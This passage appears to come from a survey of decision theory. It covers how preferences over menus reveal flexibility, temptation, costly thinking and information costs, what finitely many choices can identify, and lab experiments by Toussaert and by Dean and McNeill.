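Because we can use lotteries to identify the states and their signs, we can compare agents who sometimes want smaller menus. Dekel and colleagues say that Ben desires more flexibility than Ann if every addition that improves a menu for Ann also improves it for Ben. Theorem 2 of their 2001 paper shows that Ben then has all of Ann's positive states. If every addition that makes a menu worse for Ann also makes it worse for Ben, he desires more restrictions than she does and has all of her negative states.

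Theorem 2 also includes the earlier result that if Ben is more uncertain than Ann, he has all of her states. "More uncertain" means that every addition to a menu that matters to Ann also matters to Ben, even if they disagree about whether it is good. For example, Ben may pay to keep cake off a menu when Ann would pay to add it.

The converse of the theorem is false. If Ann has one positive state and Ben has that state plus a negative one, then Ben has all of Ann's positive states, but an addition she welcomes may still make the menu worse for him.

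Under these strict comparisons, if Ann has only a sweet craving and Ben only a salty one, neither desires more restrictions than the other. Gul and Pesendorfer use a looser comparison, in which Ann has a greater preference for commitment if she would like to shorten every menu that Ben would, even if she would remove different options. If each has a single temptation and wants to shorten some menus but not others, this holds exactly when Ben's arrows for u and v both lie between Ann's. Ann has no reason to shorten a menu if the same option is both her best commitment and her greatest temptation. That option is also the best on the menu along any arrow between hers, so Ben has no reason to shorten the menu either.

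A greater preference for commitment doesn't imply less self-control. Preference for commitment depends on the angle between u and v, while self-control depends on the angle between v and u + v, which governs the later choice. Paying for a menu without cake is therefore poor evidence that someone would eat the cake if it were available.

### Which preference is the true one?

Calling the commitment utility u the agent's true preference and v a disturbance is an interpretation that the agent's choices may not support. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has the same preferences in both stages, so they conclude that removing an unwanted temptation makes it unambiguously better off. Robert Strotz's 1955 model instead treats the dieter as two selves with different preferences, and counts a change as an unambiguous improvement only if it benefits both. The two models imply the same choices for an agent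 that always gives in to temptation, so observing more of those choices can't settle their disagreement about welfare.

The ranking of menus may itself reflect temptation. *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (Noor 2011) models an agent drawn to menus that contain tempting options, like a hungry diner who picks a restaurant for its cake. An earlier paper, *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, argues that temptation may therefore explain why someone does not want to commit. On this view, we could treat u as the agent's considered judgement only if the agent was free from temptation when it made the menu choices we observed.

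Dekel and colleagues (2009) assume that the agent is certain about what it ought to eat. If we drop this assumption, we can rewrite any finite additive representation as a model of temptation with uncertain true preferences, often in several ways. For example, the dieter who craves either chips or cake need not always think broccoli best. On half of all evenings, the dieter might truly value chips at 6, broccoli at 3 and cake at −6, but crave cake. On the other half, the true values of chips and cake would be swapped, and the dieter would crave chips.

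Adding each evening's true values to its temptation utilities gives the same two sets of totals as before, and the two temptations are also unchanged, so every menu keeps its value. The dieter also orders the same dishes with the same frequencies, so a record of orders wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. In this account, broccoli is never the dieter's true favourite, and it is the best commitment only because committing to either snack risks getting the wrong one.

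A negative state also doesn't prove that the agent faces temptation. The physician in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* faces none, but removes treatments from the menu for fear of being judged in hindsight. One of the paper's axioms, conservatism, distinguishes the physician from the dieter. If, for every type of patient, the menu already has a treatment at least as good as the new one, adding the new one can't raise the standard used in hindsight, so the physician never objects. A dieter may object to adding cake even if committing to salad would be better in every circumstance. To use this test, the observer needs to know how each option turns out in each circumstance and how the agent ranks those outcomes when it can commit to them.

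## Different minds behind the same menu choices

The uniqueness theorem of Dekel and colleagues rules out only other sets of expected-utility states. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions even if it doesn't have expected-utility tastes, or has to think hard to learn what its tastes are. In either case, the one set that fits its choices describes the agent poorly. An observer therefore has to ask what other kinds of agent would have made the same choices, and whether any further choice would distinguish them.

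### One settled taste, many states

A footnote in the 2001 paper mentions the simplest case, a single later preference that violates expected utility. With two dishes, the diner who wanted to avoid surprises looked like someone with two possible tastes. Now suppose the diner likes steak, chicken and fish equally, and ranks lotteries over them by the sum of the squared probabilities. Any dish for certain scores 1, an even chance of two dishes scores 1/2, and an equal chance of all three scores 1/3. In the triangle of lotteries, this ranks lotteries by their distance from the centre.

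For this diner, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. The lotteries no better than a given one fill a disc around the centre, or the part of that disc inside the triangle. This set is convex, so it contains every mixture of any two lotteries in it. The diner therefore satisfies indifference to randomisation, and the other three conditions also hold, so a representation with expected-utility states exists.

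It needs infinitely many of them. The diner values a menu by its lottery farthest from the centre, and that distance is the highest value the menu's support function takes in any direction:

V(x) = max σ(s), taken over all directions s.

If a menu is a small disc of lotteries around the centre, adding one lottery just outside the disc improves the menu, whichever side the lottery is on. So the theorem assigns a whole circle of possible tastes to someone who has only one taste and knows what it is.

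This diner violates the corrected weak independence axiom, as in the two-dish case. A more direct check is whether the diner ever values flexibility. An agent with a single known later preference never does, whether or not that preference follows expected utility. So if an observer finds that the diner never values flexibility, even with lotteries on the menu, the observer can describe the diner with one later preference.

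An extreme optimist, who has the whole circle of expected-utility tastes and values each menu by the taste it would suit best, would make the same choices between menus, though. To tell the optimist from the settled diner, the observer needs a record of what the diner orders from menus, like the one Ahn and Sarver use. If a menu offers steak and a lottery with a 90% chance of chicken and a 10% chance of fish, the settled diner scores these at 1 and 0.82 and always orders the steak. The optimist's taste varies, so the optimist orders the lottery on some evenings.

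### A pessimist with no probabilities

A more general problem comes from Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*. They prove that any monotonic ranking of menus has a representation of the form

V(x) = min over s of [max u(b, s)], with the inner maximum over all b in x.

This agent expects to have the least convenient taste and to order the best dish for that taste. It assigns no probabilities to its possible tastes. The result also holds for every set of values V that represents the ranking, so the formula matches the values themselves as well as their order.

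The formula is so flexible because we can invent a state for each menu. In the state for menu y, every option in y is worth V(y) and every other option is worth as much as the full menu. A menu x that contains anything outside y gets the full menu's value, the highest possible, in that state. If x lies inside y, it gets V(y), which by monotonicity is at least V(x). So x does worst in the state invented for x itself, where it gets exactly V(x).

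The diner who will probably want steak values {steak} at 9.2 and {steak, chicken} at 9.8. A pessimist can value all seven menus exactly as this diner does. In the pessimist's state for {steak}, steak is worth 9.2 and the other dishes 9.8. Adding chicken to {steak} is therefore worth 0.6 to the pessimist too, but this gain doesn't come from a 10% chance of wanting chicken, as the diner's does. Bets with menus as prizes can't distinguish the two, because their menu values are the same.

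There is a representation of this kind even for the diner who trusts the fish only where there are oysters, whom Kreps's formula couldn't represent. Read literally, the pessimistic version implies that this diner, when offered steak and oysters, dreads an evening when only fish will satisfy him, but he has no such fear.

A desire for flexibility is still a sign of more than one possible taste, because the pessimist's formula with one state gives no value to flexibility. But the inference from menu choices to beliefs is in trouble, at least if beliefs are probabilities. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 exist only if the agent adds up its states, and a pessimist who doesn't add them up fits just as well. (Observers who infer a reward from behaviour have the same trouble when they don't know how the agent plans.)

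Menus of lotteries don't remove the difficulty by themselves. The construction works for them too, but its invented states have only two levels of utility and so generally violate expected utility. If the observer requires the states to satisfy expected utility and the agent satisfies independence, the aggregator must be a weighted sum, which rules out the pessimist. This result depends on the observer's requirement, because as long as an agent never prefers a shorter menu, no choice between menus can show that it isn't a pessimist of this general kind.

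The frequencies of later orders don't distinguish the two diners either, since a pessimist may well order steak on nine evenings out of ten. Changing the odds would be more useful. Suppose both diners hear and believe a forecast that raises the chance of wanting chicken from 10% to 20%, without ruling out either taste. The value of adding chicken to {steak} rises from 0.6 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the diner who weighs probabilities, and stays at 0.6 for the pessimist. However, it is hard to find news about a diner's own tastes that the diner will believe.

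### Deciding how hard to think

So far, the agent has learned what it wants by dinner time without any effort. In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, Ergin and Sarver (2010) study an agent that has to think to work out what it wants. The agent dislikes thinking and, after seeing the menu, decides how much of it to do.

In their example, a coin toss decides between a seafood restaurant serving tuna and salmon and a steak restaurant serving filet mignon and ribeye. The diner can order after the coin lands or name a dish for each restaurant beforehand. Naming both dishes beforehand amounts to choosing from the equal mixture of the two menus.

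Suppose one fish dish will be worth 10 to the diner and the other 6, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The diner can find out which is better by thinking, but the effort lowers the diner's payoff by 1.5. The same is true of the two steaks. A dish picked without thinking is worth 8 on average, and thinking first gives 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so each restaurant is worth 8.5. If the diner has to order before the toss, thinking about fish is wasted half the time. Its expected benefit falls from 2 to 1, which is less than the 1.5 lost to effort. The same holds for steak, so the diner doesn't think about either menu, and the mixture is worth only 8.

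Independence would make the mixture worth 8.5, like the two menus in it, so this diner violates it. Ergin and Sarver replace independence with two weaker axioms:

- **Aversion to contingent planning.** If menu x is at least as good as menu y, then x is at least as good as any mixture of x and y.
- **Independence of degenerate decisions.** If an agent prefers x to y after mixing each with the same single lottery, it still does when another lottery replaces that one in the same proportion. A single lottery leaves nothing to decide, so it doesn't affect how much thinking is worthwhile.

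Together with weak order, monotonicity and continuity (including a version of L continuity), these axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks menus by

V(x) = max over G of { E[max E(u(b) | G)] − c(G) }, with the inner maximum over all b in x.

G is a way of thinking, and c(G) is its cost. After thinking, the diner assigns each option b a revised expected utility, E(u(b) | G), and orders the option with the highest value. The outer E averages over everything the diner might learn. The diner chooses the way of thinking that gives the highest average utility minus cost for this menu. If reading the menu takes no effort, extra dishes never do any harm, because the diner can ignore them.

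The agent in this formula still satisfies indifference to randomisation, so Dekel and colleagues' theorem assigns it a unique set of expected-utility states. But these states describe the agent's tastes when it stops thinking. In the fish example (with going hungry as a third prize), the observer would find a state that favours tuna, one that favours salmon, and one that is indifferent between them. The indifferent state arises when the diner doesn't think about the choice. Someone who counted the states would wrongly conclude that the diner has three possible tastes instead of two.

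Ergin and Sarver give two accounts of an agent's thinking that an observer cannot tell apart from any choices between menus. In one, a diner has a favourite among three dishes, worth 2, while the others are worth −1. In the other, the diner dislikes one dish, worth −2, while the others are worth 1. In both accounts, each dish is equally likely to be the one that differs, and the diner can answer only one question by thinking, such as whether that dish is the steak.

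| What the diner learns | Chance | Steak | Each other dish | Chance × steak | Chance × each other dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak is the favourite | 1/3 | 2 | −1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Steak isn't the favourite | 2/3 | −1 | 1/2 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Steak is the dish to avoid | 1/3 | −2 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Steak isn't the dish to avoid | 2/3 | 1 | −1/2 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

Multiplying probability by utility gives the same results in both accounts, so every menu has the same value in both. The observer therefore can't tell from menu choices whether the diner has a favourite or an aversion, however much effort the diner's thinking takes.

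For each useful way of thinking, the observer can identify the tastes it may lead to, the product of probability and stakes for each taste, and the cost. Ergin and Sarver prove that any two such descriptions of the same agent differ only in the unit used for all the products and costs, and in a constant added to every cost. A way of thinking that is never strictly the best for any menu doesn't affect the agent's choices between menus, so the observer can't know whether the agent is capable of it.

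All of this depends on the menus containing lotteries. For menus of ordinary dishes, Haluk Ergin showed in 2003 that a ranking fits a model of costly contemplation if and only if it is monotonic. The model of the pessimist fits exactly the same rankings. Gorno and Natenzon show that the two models imply different behaviour at the second stage, so a record of what the agent orders helps somewhat to tell the models apart.

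Lotteries can help separate the thinker from a diner who fits the additive model, because the thinker wants the coin to land before the order and the other diner doesn't care whether it lands before or after. Wanting an early toss shows that the diner has something to do between the toss and the order. That something may not be costly thinking, since a diner who has to buy the wine by noon also wants an early toss.

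### What facts cost to learn

The agent may instead have fixed tastes and pay, in time or effort, to learn facts. Economists call this rational inattention. de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, showed how to find these hidden costs from what an agent will pay for different menus. For any information π, the cost is

c(π) = the largest value, over all menus x, of [the worth of x to someone who has π for free − V(x)].

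The agent could always acquire the information π at cost c(π), so the value V(x) of a menu x is at least its value if π were free, minus c(π). The two are equal when π is the information the agent would choose for that menu.

Suppose the fish is equally likely to be fresh or stale, and a correct guess wins a prize worth t. The agent can find out for certain at a cost of 0.3 and has no other way to learn anything. The bet would be worth t if information were free, but to the agent it is worth t/2 or t − 0.3, whichever is greater. At t = 0.4, the agent guesses blindly and the shortfall is 0.2. The shortfall reaches 0.3 at t = 0.6 and stays there for any larger prize, so the observer can find the cost of information by raising t until the shortfall stops growing.

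The costs are unique once the agent's utility scale is fixed, provided that learning nothing is free, the costs are convex, and more informative reports never cost less. These restrictions are partly conventions. If a vague report cost more than an exact one, the agent would get the exact one and ignore the extra detail, so the observer would never see the higher cost.

de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, ask when the costs have the simpler form that most applied work assumes. In that form, each belief the agent might end up with has a price, and information costs the average of the prices of the beliefs it leads to. They add two axioms to the 2017 model:

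- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If two menus and their overlap are all equally good, so is their union. (This is a weak form of Kreps's ordinal submodularity, and applies only when the additions on both sides are worthless.)
- **Ignorance equivalence.** For every menu, some single option is exactly as good as the menu and adds nothing to it. An agent with that option could skip the learning and be no worse off.

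A rationally inattentive agent satisfies both axioms if and only if its costs have the averaged form and the prices are smooth enough. The price of each belief is then also unique after a suitable normalisation.

The smoothness condition has consequences for behaviour, as one of the paper's examples shows. An agent thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and can do nothing, which is worth 0. Option a gains 19/16 if the claim is true and loses 21/16 if it is false, and option b does the reverse. The cost of reaching belief p is |p − 1/2| + (p − 1/2)², so certainty costs 3/4. If only a is added to the menu, certainty brings an average of 19/32, which is less than it costs, and no partial information is worth its cost either. The same is true if only b is added. With both on the menu, certainty brings 19/16 every time, for a net value of 7/16. (The paper gives 3/8, which looks like an arithmetical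 slip.) Adding both options is therefore valuable even though adding either alone is not, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. This happens because the cost function has a kink at p = 1/2, which makes even a small step away from the original belief costly.

We could identify this agent immediately from a record of its later choices. When the menu offers a but not b, the agent learns nothing and never picks a. When b is added, it learns the truth and picks a half the time. This increase can't happen in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of random choice, or with an agent that gets the same information whatever is on the menu.

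### A future the agent can't fill in

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, describe a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies that violates independence, a possibility that Dekel and colleagues had left open. Suppose an agent foresees only that "something happens" and is indifferent between committing to steak and committing to chicken. It knows that details it can't describe will affect how good each dish turns out to be, and suspects that they will spoil whichever one it orders. An even lottery over the two dishes, decided by a coin flip after the order, is harder to spoil, so the agent strictly prefers it to either dish, as the cautious agent did.

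The right formula depends on what the agent expects to know at dinner. It may expect to know its taste by then, but be unable to settle on the odds in advance. It then considers a whole set Π of probability distributions over tastes and uses the least favourable one:

V(x) = min over π in Π of [Σ π(u) · max u(b)].

Or it may expect to be partly in the dark even at dinner. It will then have only a hint, U, which is a set of tastes that might be the right one, and it will order whatever is best in the worst case:

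V(x) = Σ μ(U) · max [min u(b)], with the minimum over all u in U.

Here μ(U) is the probability of getting hint U. Suppose steak is worth 1 and chicken 0 under one taste, and the reverse under the other. The table compares a diner who thinks the tastes are equally likely, a diner who will know their taste but doesn't know the odds, and a diner who will never find out their taste. "Coin" means that a fair coin, tossed after the diner orders, decides the dish.

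| Menu | Knows the odds | Will know the taste, not the odds | In the dark at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} or {chicken} | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {coin} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {steak, chicken, coin} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two questions are therefore enough to tell the three diners apart. Only the diner who knows the odds is indifferent between {coin} and {steak}. Only the diner who won't know which dish to order wants the coin added to {steak, chicken}, since having both dishes on the menu doesn't help that diner.

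The observer can identify less about these agents than about an additive agent. For the agent that will know its taste, many sets Π can fit the same choices, and only the smallest is unique. For the agent that will still be unsure of its taste, the probabilities of the hints are unique, but to identify them the observer needs the agent's ranking of lotteries over menus. This agent must also be certain which outcomes are best and worst, and how good they are. Epstein and colleagues call such assumptions "excess baggage".

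*Subjective states* (Epstein and Seo, 2009) gives axioms for a range of hypotheses about the agent's later preferences, and establishes a sense in which a ranking of random menus identifies the states. The 2007 paper adapts its central axiom from this work and from Nehring's indirect stochastic dominance. Nehring's axiom considered every set of dishes the agent might turn out to want, whereas here the observer has to list the sets of lotteries the agent might consider good enough. A list that allows for a preference for mixing leads to the agent in the dark. If we also require the lotteries that aren't good enough to form a convex set, the result is expected utility. A diner who wants the coin added refutes this narrower list, but the observer still has to think of a better one.

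Agents that fear unknown details also differ from the reluctant thinker over the timing of the toss. They want the coin to land after they order, while the reluctant thinker wants it to land before. *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2012) covers both with one model, in which the agent behaves as if somebody takes an unobservable action between the two stages at which information arrives.

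Choices can't always distinguish an agent who is unsure of its tastes from one who knows them. If the unsure agent expects only one possible hint, it ranks lotteries by their worst utility under the tastes in that hint. This ranking is a single later preference that violates expected utility, and a diner who knows they enjoy letting a coin decide could have the same one. The two rank every menu the same way and choose the same things from it, so neither kind of choice can show whether someone who asks for the coin doesn't know what they want or wants to be surprised.

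## How much can be learned from finitely many choices

The uniqueness theorems start from an agent's complete ranking of menus, which no observer ever has. With n options whose outcomes are certain, there are 2ⁿ − 1 menus, since each option is either on a menu or off it and an empty menu doesn't count. Three dishes make 7 menus, and ten make 1,023. Ranking 1,023 menus can take more than 8,700 comparisons, even if the observer uses the earlier answers to choose each new comparison. If menus can include lotteries, there are infinitely many menus, so finitely many choices can't cover them all.

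### What a few choices show

Suppose a diner has to pick one of two menus and takes {steak, chicken} over {steak}. The diner may prefer the longer menu, or may be indifferent and have picked it arbitrarily. Someone who is indifferent between all menus could make any set of such choices, so forced choices alone can't refute anything. Adding money solves this, because a diner who turns down {steak} plus one cent in favour of {steak, chicken} must strictly prefer the longer menu, assuming they like money.

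With payments, one choice can refute monotonicity, and a few can refute transitivity or independence. No finite record of choices can refute continuity, because it concerns arbitrarily small changes to a menu. Kreps's ordinal submodularity is harder to refute than monotonicity, because the observer has to find that fish adds nothing to {steak} but something to {steak, oysters}. It is hard to show that the fish adds nothing, because if the smallest payment on offer is one cent, a diner who values the fish at half a cent will also look indifferent to it.

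A few choices can also put a lower limit on the number of states. If the agent strictly prefers a menu to the same menu without one of its options, that option must be the only best one on the menu in some state. If this holds for each of k options on a menu, the agent has at least k states.

Payró's result on finite data implies that there is no matching upper limit. An observer who finds no sign of a taste for fish learns only that any such taste is worth less to the diner than the smallest payment.

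### Getting closer with more questions

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, studied an observer who asks an ever-growing list of questions, each a choice between two alternatives. At every stage, the observer picks some preference that fits all the answers so far. Apart from a technical condition on the set of alternatives, they need three assumptions to prove that these guesses converge to the agent's true preference, however the observer picks them:

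- **Exhaustive questions.** The alternatives in the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and the observer eventually asks about every pair of them.
- **Local strictness.** If x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives as close as we like to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- **A closed class.** The observer considers only a certain class of preferences, and any limit of preferences in that class is also in it.

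One of their examples shows why the class must be closed. Suppose the alternatives are amounts of money from zero to one dollar, and the agent prefers more. A rival preference ranks zero equal to a full dollar, ranks some tiny amount worst, and prefers more from there on. If the questions never include zero, any finite list of answers fits a rival whose worst amount is smaller than every amount in the questions. As the list grows, the worst amount can move towards zero. The guesses then converge to a preference that ranks zero equal to every other amount, and the observer never discovers the mistake. Restricting the class to preferences that rank more money higher would have excluded these rivals.

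A similar requirement works for menus of lotteries. Chambers and colleagues consider convex menus that have some thickness and whose lotteries give every prize a positive probability. With three prizes, the observer could ask about polygons whose corners have rational probabilities. The agent must strictly prefer one menu to another whenever every expected-utility maximiser who knew their own taste would do so, and its preferences must satisfy a weak form of transitivity. These assumptions cover any agent that adds up utilities across states with positive weights, as well as the cautious agent that looks only at its worst state. They exclude the dieter, who can be worse off with a menu that is better for every taste if the improvement is greatest for the craving.

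The proof doesn't assume independence, so the observer can estimate the ranking first and then check whether it satisfies independence. But even if the estimated rankings converge, the estimated states may not. Suppose the diner has two tastes, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the diner was never exactly indifferent between the menus offered, the observer could add a third taste with a small enough weight and still fit every answer. More answers may require a smaller weight, but it can always stay above zero. As the weight shrinks, the estimated menu values approach the true ones, but every estimate still has three states instead of two.

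A related problem is that estimated utilities can converge to the wrong limit even when every estimate ranks everything correctly. For example, if each new estimate's utilities are half the size of the previous ones, they converge to zero, which describes an agent that is indifferent to everything. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, therefore argue that uniqueness of a representation is not enough to recover it from finite data. They prove that for bets with money prizes, where paying more in every state of the world makes a bet better, an observer who can recover the ranking can also recover beliefs and utilities. Their theorem covers observable states of the world, so it doesn't apply directly to subjective states.

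Real agents also make mistakes, so there may be no preference in the class that fits all the answers. The 2019 paper's solution is to pick the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This preference converges to the agent's true one if the observer draws the questions at random from the whole set of alternatives, ties almost never occur, and the agent is always more likely to choose the better alternative than the worse one. The observer doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

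Convergence could be slow, however. Chambers and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of questions needed to estimate expected-utility preferences over lotteries with three prizes, assuming the chance of a mistake stays safely below one half. The bound grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 65,536. Far fewer questions may be enough in practice.

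### Asking for choices from menus

An observer can instead ask an agent to choose from menus. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out exactly which preferences the observer can tell apart this way. The result assumes that the agent has one fixed ranking of finitely many options, without ties, and picks their favourite from each menu. It doesn't cover choices between menus, so it doesn't bear on the value of flexibility. Two rankings belong to the same type if they lead to the same picks from every menu in the experiment. The observer wants to learn only the agent's type, perhaps to protect the agent's privacy.

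Three dishes can be ranked in six ways. If we connect each pair of rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring dishes, the rankings form a hexagon. The table lists the hexagon's six sides. S stands for steak, C for chicken and F for fish, and each ranking starts with the favourite.

| Rankings to separate | What differs | Menus that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| SCF and SFC | C and F, in the bottom two places | {C, F} |
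| CFS and FCS | C and F, in the top two places | {C, F} or all three |
| CSF and CFS | S and F, in the bottom two places | {S, F} |
| SFC and FSC | S and F, in the top two places | {S, F} or all three |
| FSC and FCS | S and C, in the bottom two places | {S, C} |
| SCF and CSF | S and C, in the top two places | {S, C} or all three |

Someone who likes steak best will pick it from any menu that has it, so only a choice between chicken and fish, the menu {C, F}, can reveal their second choice. That menu also separates CFS from FCS, the two rankings that put steak last, so an observer can't learn the order of chicken and fish for people who like steak best without also learning it for people who like steak least.

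The reverse is possible, but only with the full menu. Suppose the observer wants to separate all the rankings except SCF and SFC. Separating FSC from FCS requires {S, C}, and separating CSF from CFS requires {S, F}. Only {C, F} and the full menu separate CFS from FCS, and {C, F} would also separate SCF from SFC, so the observer must use the full menu. These three menus make exactly the required distinctions, and any experiment that does so must include them.

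With three options, there are 16 possible experiments, counting the one with no menus. They produce 15 different sets of types, because the full menu adds nothing if the observer already has all three pairs. The six rankings can be sorted into groups in 203 ways, so an observer cannot obtain most of these groupings exactly.

Kumar proves that, for any number of options, every grouping that an experiment can obtain has a unique smallest experiment, and every other experiment that obtains the grouping includes it. The smallest experiment that reveals the complete ranking of ten dishes consists of all 45 pairs. No pair can be left out, because two rankings that differ only in the order of their bottom two dishes lead to the same pick from every menu except that pair.

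The theorem also limits what a company can learn from a product survey without learning more than it asked for. If the survey treats all products alike, it can ask for a customer's favourite acceptable product or for all the acceptable ones, but not for just the best two of three or more products.

Choices from menus can also answer some questions that choices between menus can't. For example, on an evening when the agent that ranks menus by length likes b1 best, we can find its second choice by offering it {b2, b3}. But if the agent's tastes vary, all the answers have to come from the same evening.

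### Experiments on temptation and thinking

Laboratory experiments on menu choice have used very few menus. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, had 120 people at New York University watch a changing number on a screen for 45 minutes. At five random times, they had to enter the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. They were tempted with a strange personal story by somebody else in the room, which they could read if they gave up the pay for one of the five answers.

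The participants ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a choice during the task. A random procedure then assigned each participant a menu, with better odds for the ones they ranked higher. Half the time, it gave them the choice regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could observe how people behaved when they had a choice they didn't want.

Three menus can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36%), put no story first, the choice between the two second, and the story last. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people rank the menus this way when they expect to resist temptation, but only with effort. Only 2.5% put no story first and tied the other two menus, as people who were sure they would give in would be expected to do.

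Toussaert also asked how much money or extra work people would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. Correcting the rankings with these answers reduced the share who expected a struggle to 23%. The original 43 people would give up an average of 14 cents, in money or equivalent work, to avoid the choice. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, that amount is the cost of self-control.

The same ranking would fit people who expect to give in some of the time and feel no temptation otherwise. Their later behaviour makes this unlikely. Of the 43 people, 27 had the choice during the task, and only one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice. Having the choice may also have been distracting. About 32% of people who had it answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those without access to the story. The gap was similar after Toussaert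 adjusted for people's rankings, but the evidence for it was weak.

The results are less favourable to set betweenness, the axiom behind the model. Of the 13 possible rankings, 6 violate it, so people answering at random would violate it 46% of the time. At least 41% of the participants violated it in their original rankings, mostly because they preferred having the choice to having either option alone. After the correction for payments, at least 25% still violated it. The experiment couldn't test completeness or transitivity, because the participants had to rank all three menus.

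People may also want a smaller menu to avoid the effort of choosing. Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, tested this by letting people have a computer randomly cut down a large set of lotteries before they chose. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, reports that 48% of people let the computer replace 50 lotteries with 5, without seeing which 5. When the original set had 25 lotteries, 32% did so.

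A random selection gives no information about which lotteries are good, so these people weren't relying on the computer's judgement. Fear of regret probably doesn't explain their choices either, because people behaved much the same whether or not they expected to find out afterwards which lottery was best. Salgado found that the effects persisted as people gained experience with the task.

Ergin and Sarver's reluctant thinker wouldn't behave this way, because that agent can ignore extra options without effort. Ortoleva instead subtracts a cost of thinking from the value of the menu's contents. The cost is zero for a menu with one option and can rise as options are added. An observer who left out this cost could mistake a dislike of long menus for temptation.

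### An experiment on flexibility

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, tested Ahn and Sarver's link between the choice of a menu and the later choice from it. They hired 239 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, a high contract paid 40 cents for 50, and a flexible contract let the worker do either. Everybody worked under each contract once, then chose between contracts with small payments attached, and then worked under one of the contracts they had chosen.

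About half the participants gave answers that made no sense, such as choosing a contract over 50 cents when the contract could never pay that much. Of the remaining 124, 35% would pay to have the flexible contract instead of either of the others. The share rises to 48% if we include people who would do so for at least one version of the low contract, which required 20, 15, 10 or 5 sums. Only 6% would pay for a less flexible contract, whereas 45% of Toussaert's participants ranked having no story above both other menus. Toussaert's experiment was designed to tempt people, so we can't infer from either figure how common a desire for commitment is in general.

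To test whether uncertainty causes the desire for flexibility, Dean and McNeill ran a second experiment with 149 people and kept 61 of them. The 40-cent option now required 30 sums, 70 sums, or either 30 or 70, decided by a coin toss after the worker had chosen a contract. The share who would pay for flexibility was 23% with 30 sums and 16% with 70, but 41% with the coin toss.

In the main experiment, most people who used an option were willing to pay for it. Of those who had done 20 sums under the flexible contract, 83% would pay to add the 20-sum option to the high contract, and 71% of those who had done 50 would pay for the 50-sum option. People who would pay for an option were also more likely to have used it. Among those who would pay for the 20-sum option, 37% had done 20 sums, compared with 9% of the others. For the 50-sum option, the figures were 77% and 42%.

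This fits Ahn and Sarver's axioms, but the test has two weaknesses. People worked under the flexible contract before they chose between contracts, so some may have paid for an option because they had just used it. Each person had also made only one choice under the flexible contract by then, so Dean and McNeill had to estimate choice frequencies by grouping people with similar preferences between contracts. Grouping would hide someone who pays for an option but never uses it if others in the group do use it.

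### The trap of pooling

Pooling can also make consistent people look inconsistent. Suppose a third of diners rank steak above chicken above fish, a third rank chicken above fish above steak, and a third rank fish above steak above chicken. Two thirds then choose {steak} over {chicken}, two thirds {chicken} over {fish}, and two thirds {fish} over {steak}. An observer who treated the majority as one person would conclude that this person violates transitivity, although every diner satisfies it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses the same pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox, to show how differences between people can be mistaken for difficulty in comparing options.

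It can happen with real data too. In a snack experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If these were one person's choice frequencies and depended only on differences in utility, the last figure should be at least 84%. The discrepancy could mean that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the figures also fit a population in which each person's choices never vary, with 39% liking fruit snacks best and 61% liking KitKat best.

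Some patterns rule out this explanation. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. At least 80% must have made both of the first two choices, so if everyone were consistent, at least 80% would choose A over C. Si turns this reasoning into a statistical test that also allows each person's choices to vary. In the snack data and in a second experiment, on judging the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain the results well.

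Pooling data on menus from different people can create an apparent desire for flexibility. Suppose half of all diners always value steak at 10 and chicken at 4, while the other half always value steak at 2 and chicken at 8. None of them would pay to have both dishes on the menu instead of just their favourite. But on average, {steak} is worth 6, {chicken} is worth 6 and {steak, chicken} is worth 9. A single diner who is equally likely to have either taste would value the menus the same way, and would also order steak half the time and chicken half the time.

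Dean and McNeill avoided this problem when they measured the desire for flexibility, because they counted only individuals who would pay for both options. They couldn't avoid it for later choices. Of the 43 people who wanted flexibility, 28 did 50 sums under the flexible contract, 12 did 20 and 3 did none. Each person's choice may vary from one occasion to the next, or most people may always do the same number of sums and wrongly expect to vary.

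Asking each person the same question many times would help, but the variation in their answers would again be hard to interpret. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, found that a large majority of people changed their answers to repeated questions, even when they knew in advance that the same question would be repeated in a row. Tastes probably don't change that quickly, so even one person's choice frequencies may partly reflect mistakes or deliberate randomisation rather than the probabilities of different subjective states.

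## Inferring a reward function from a policy

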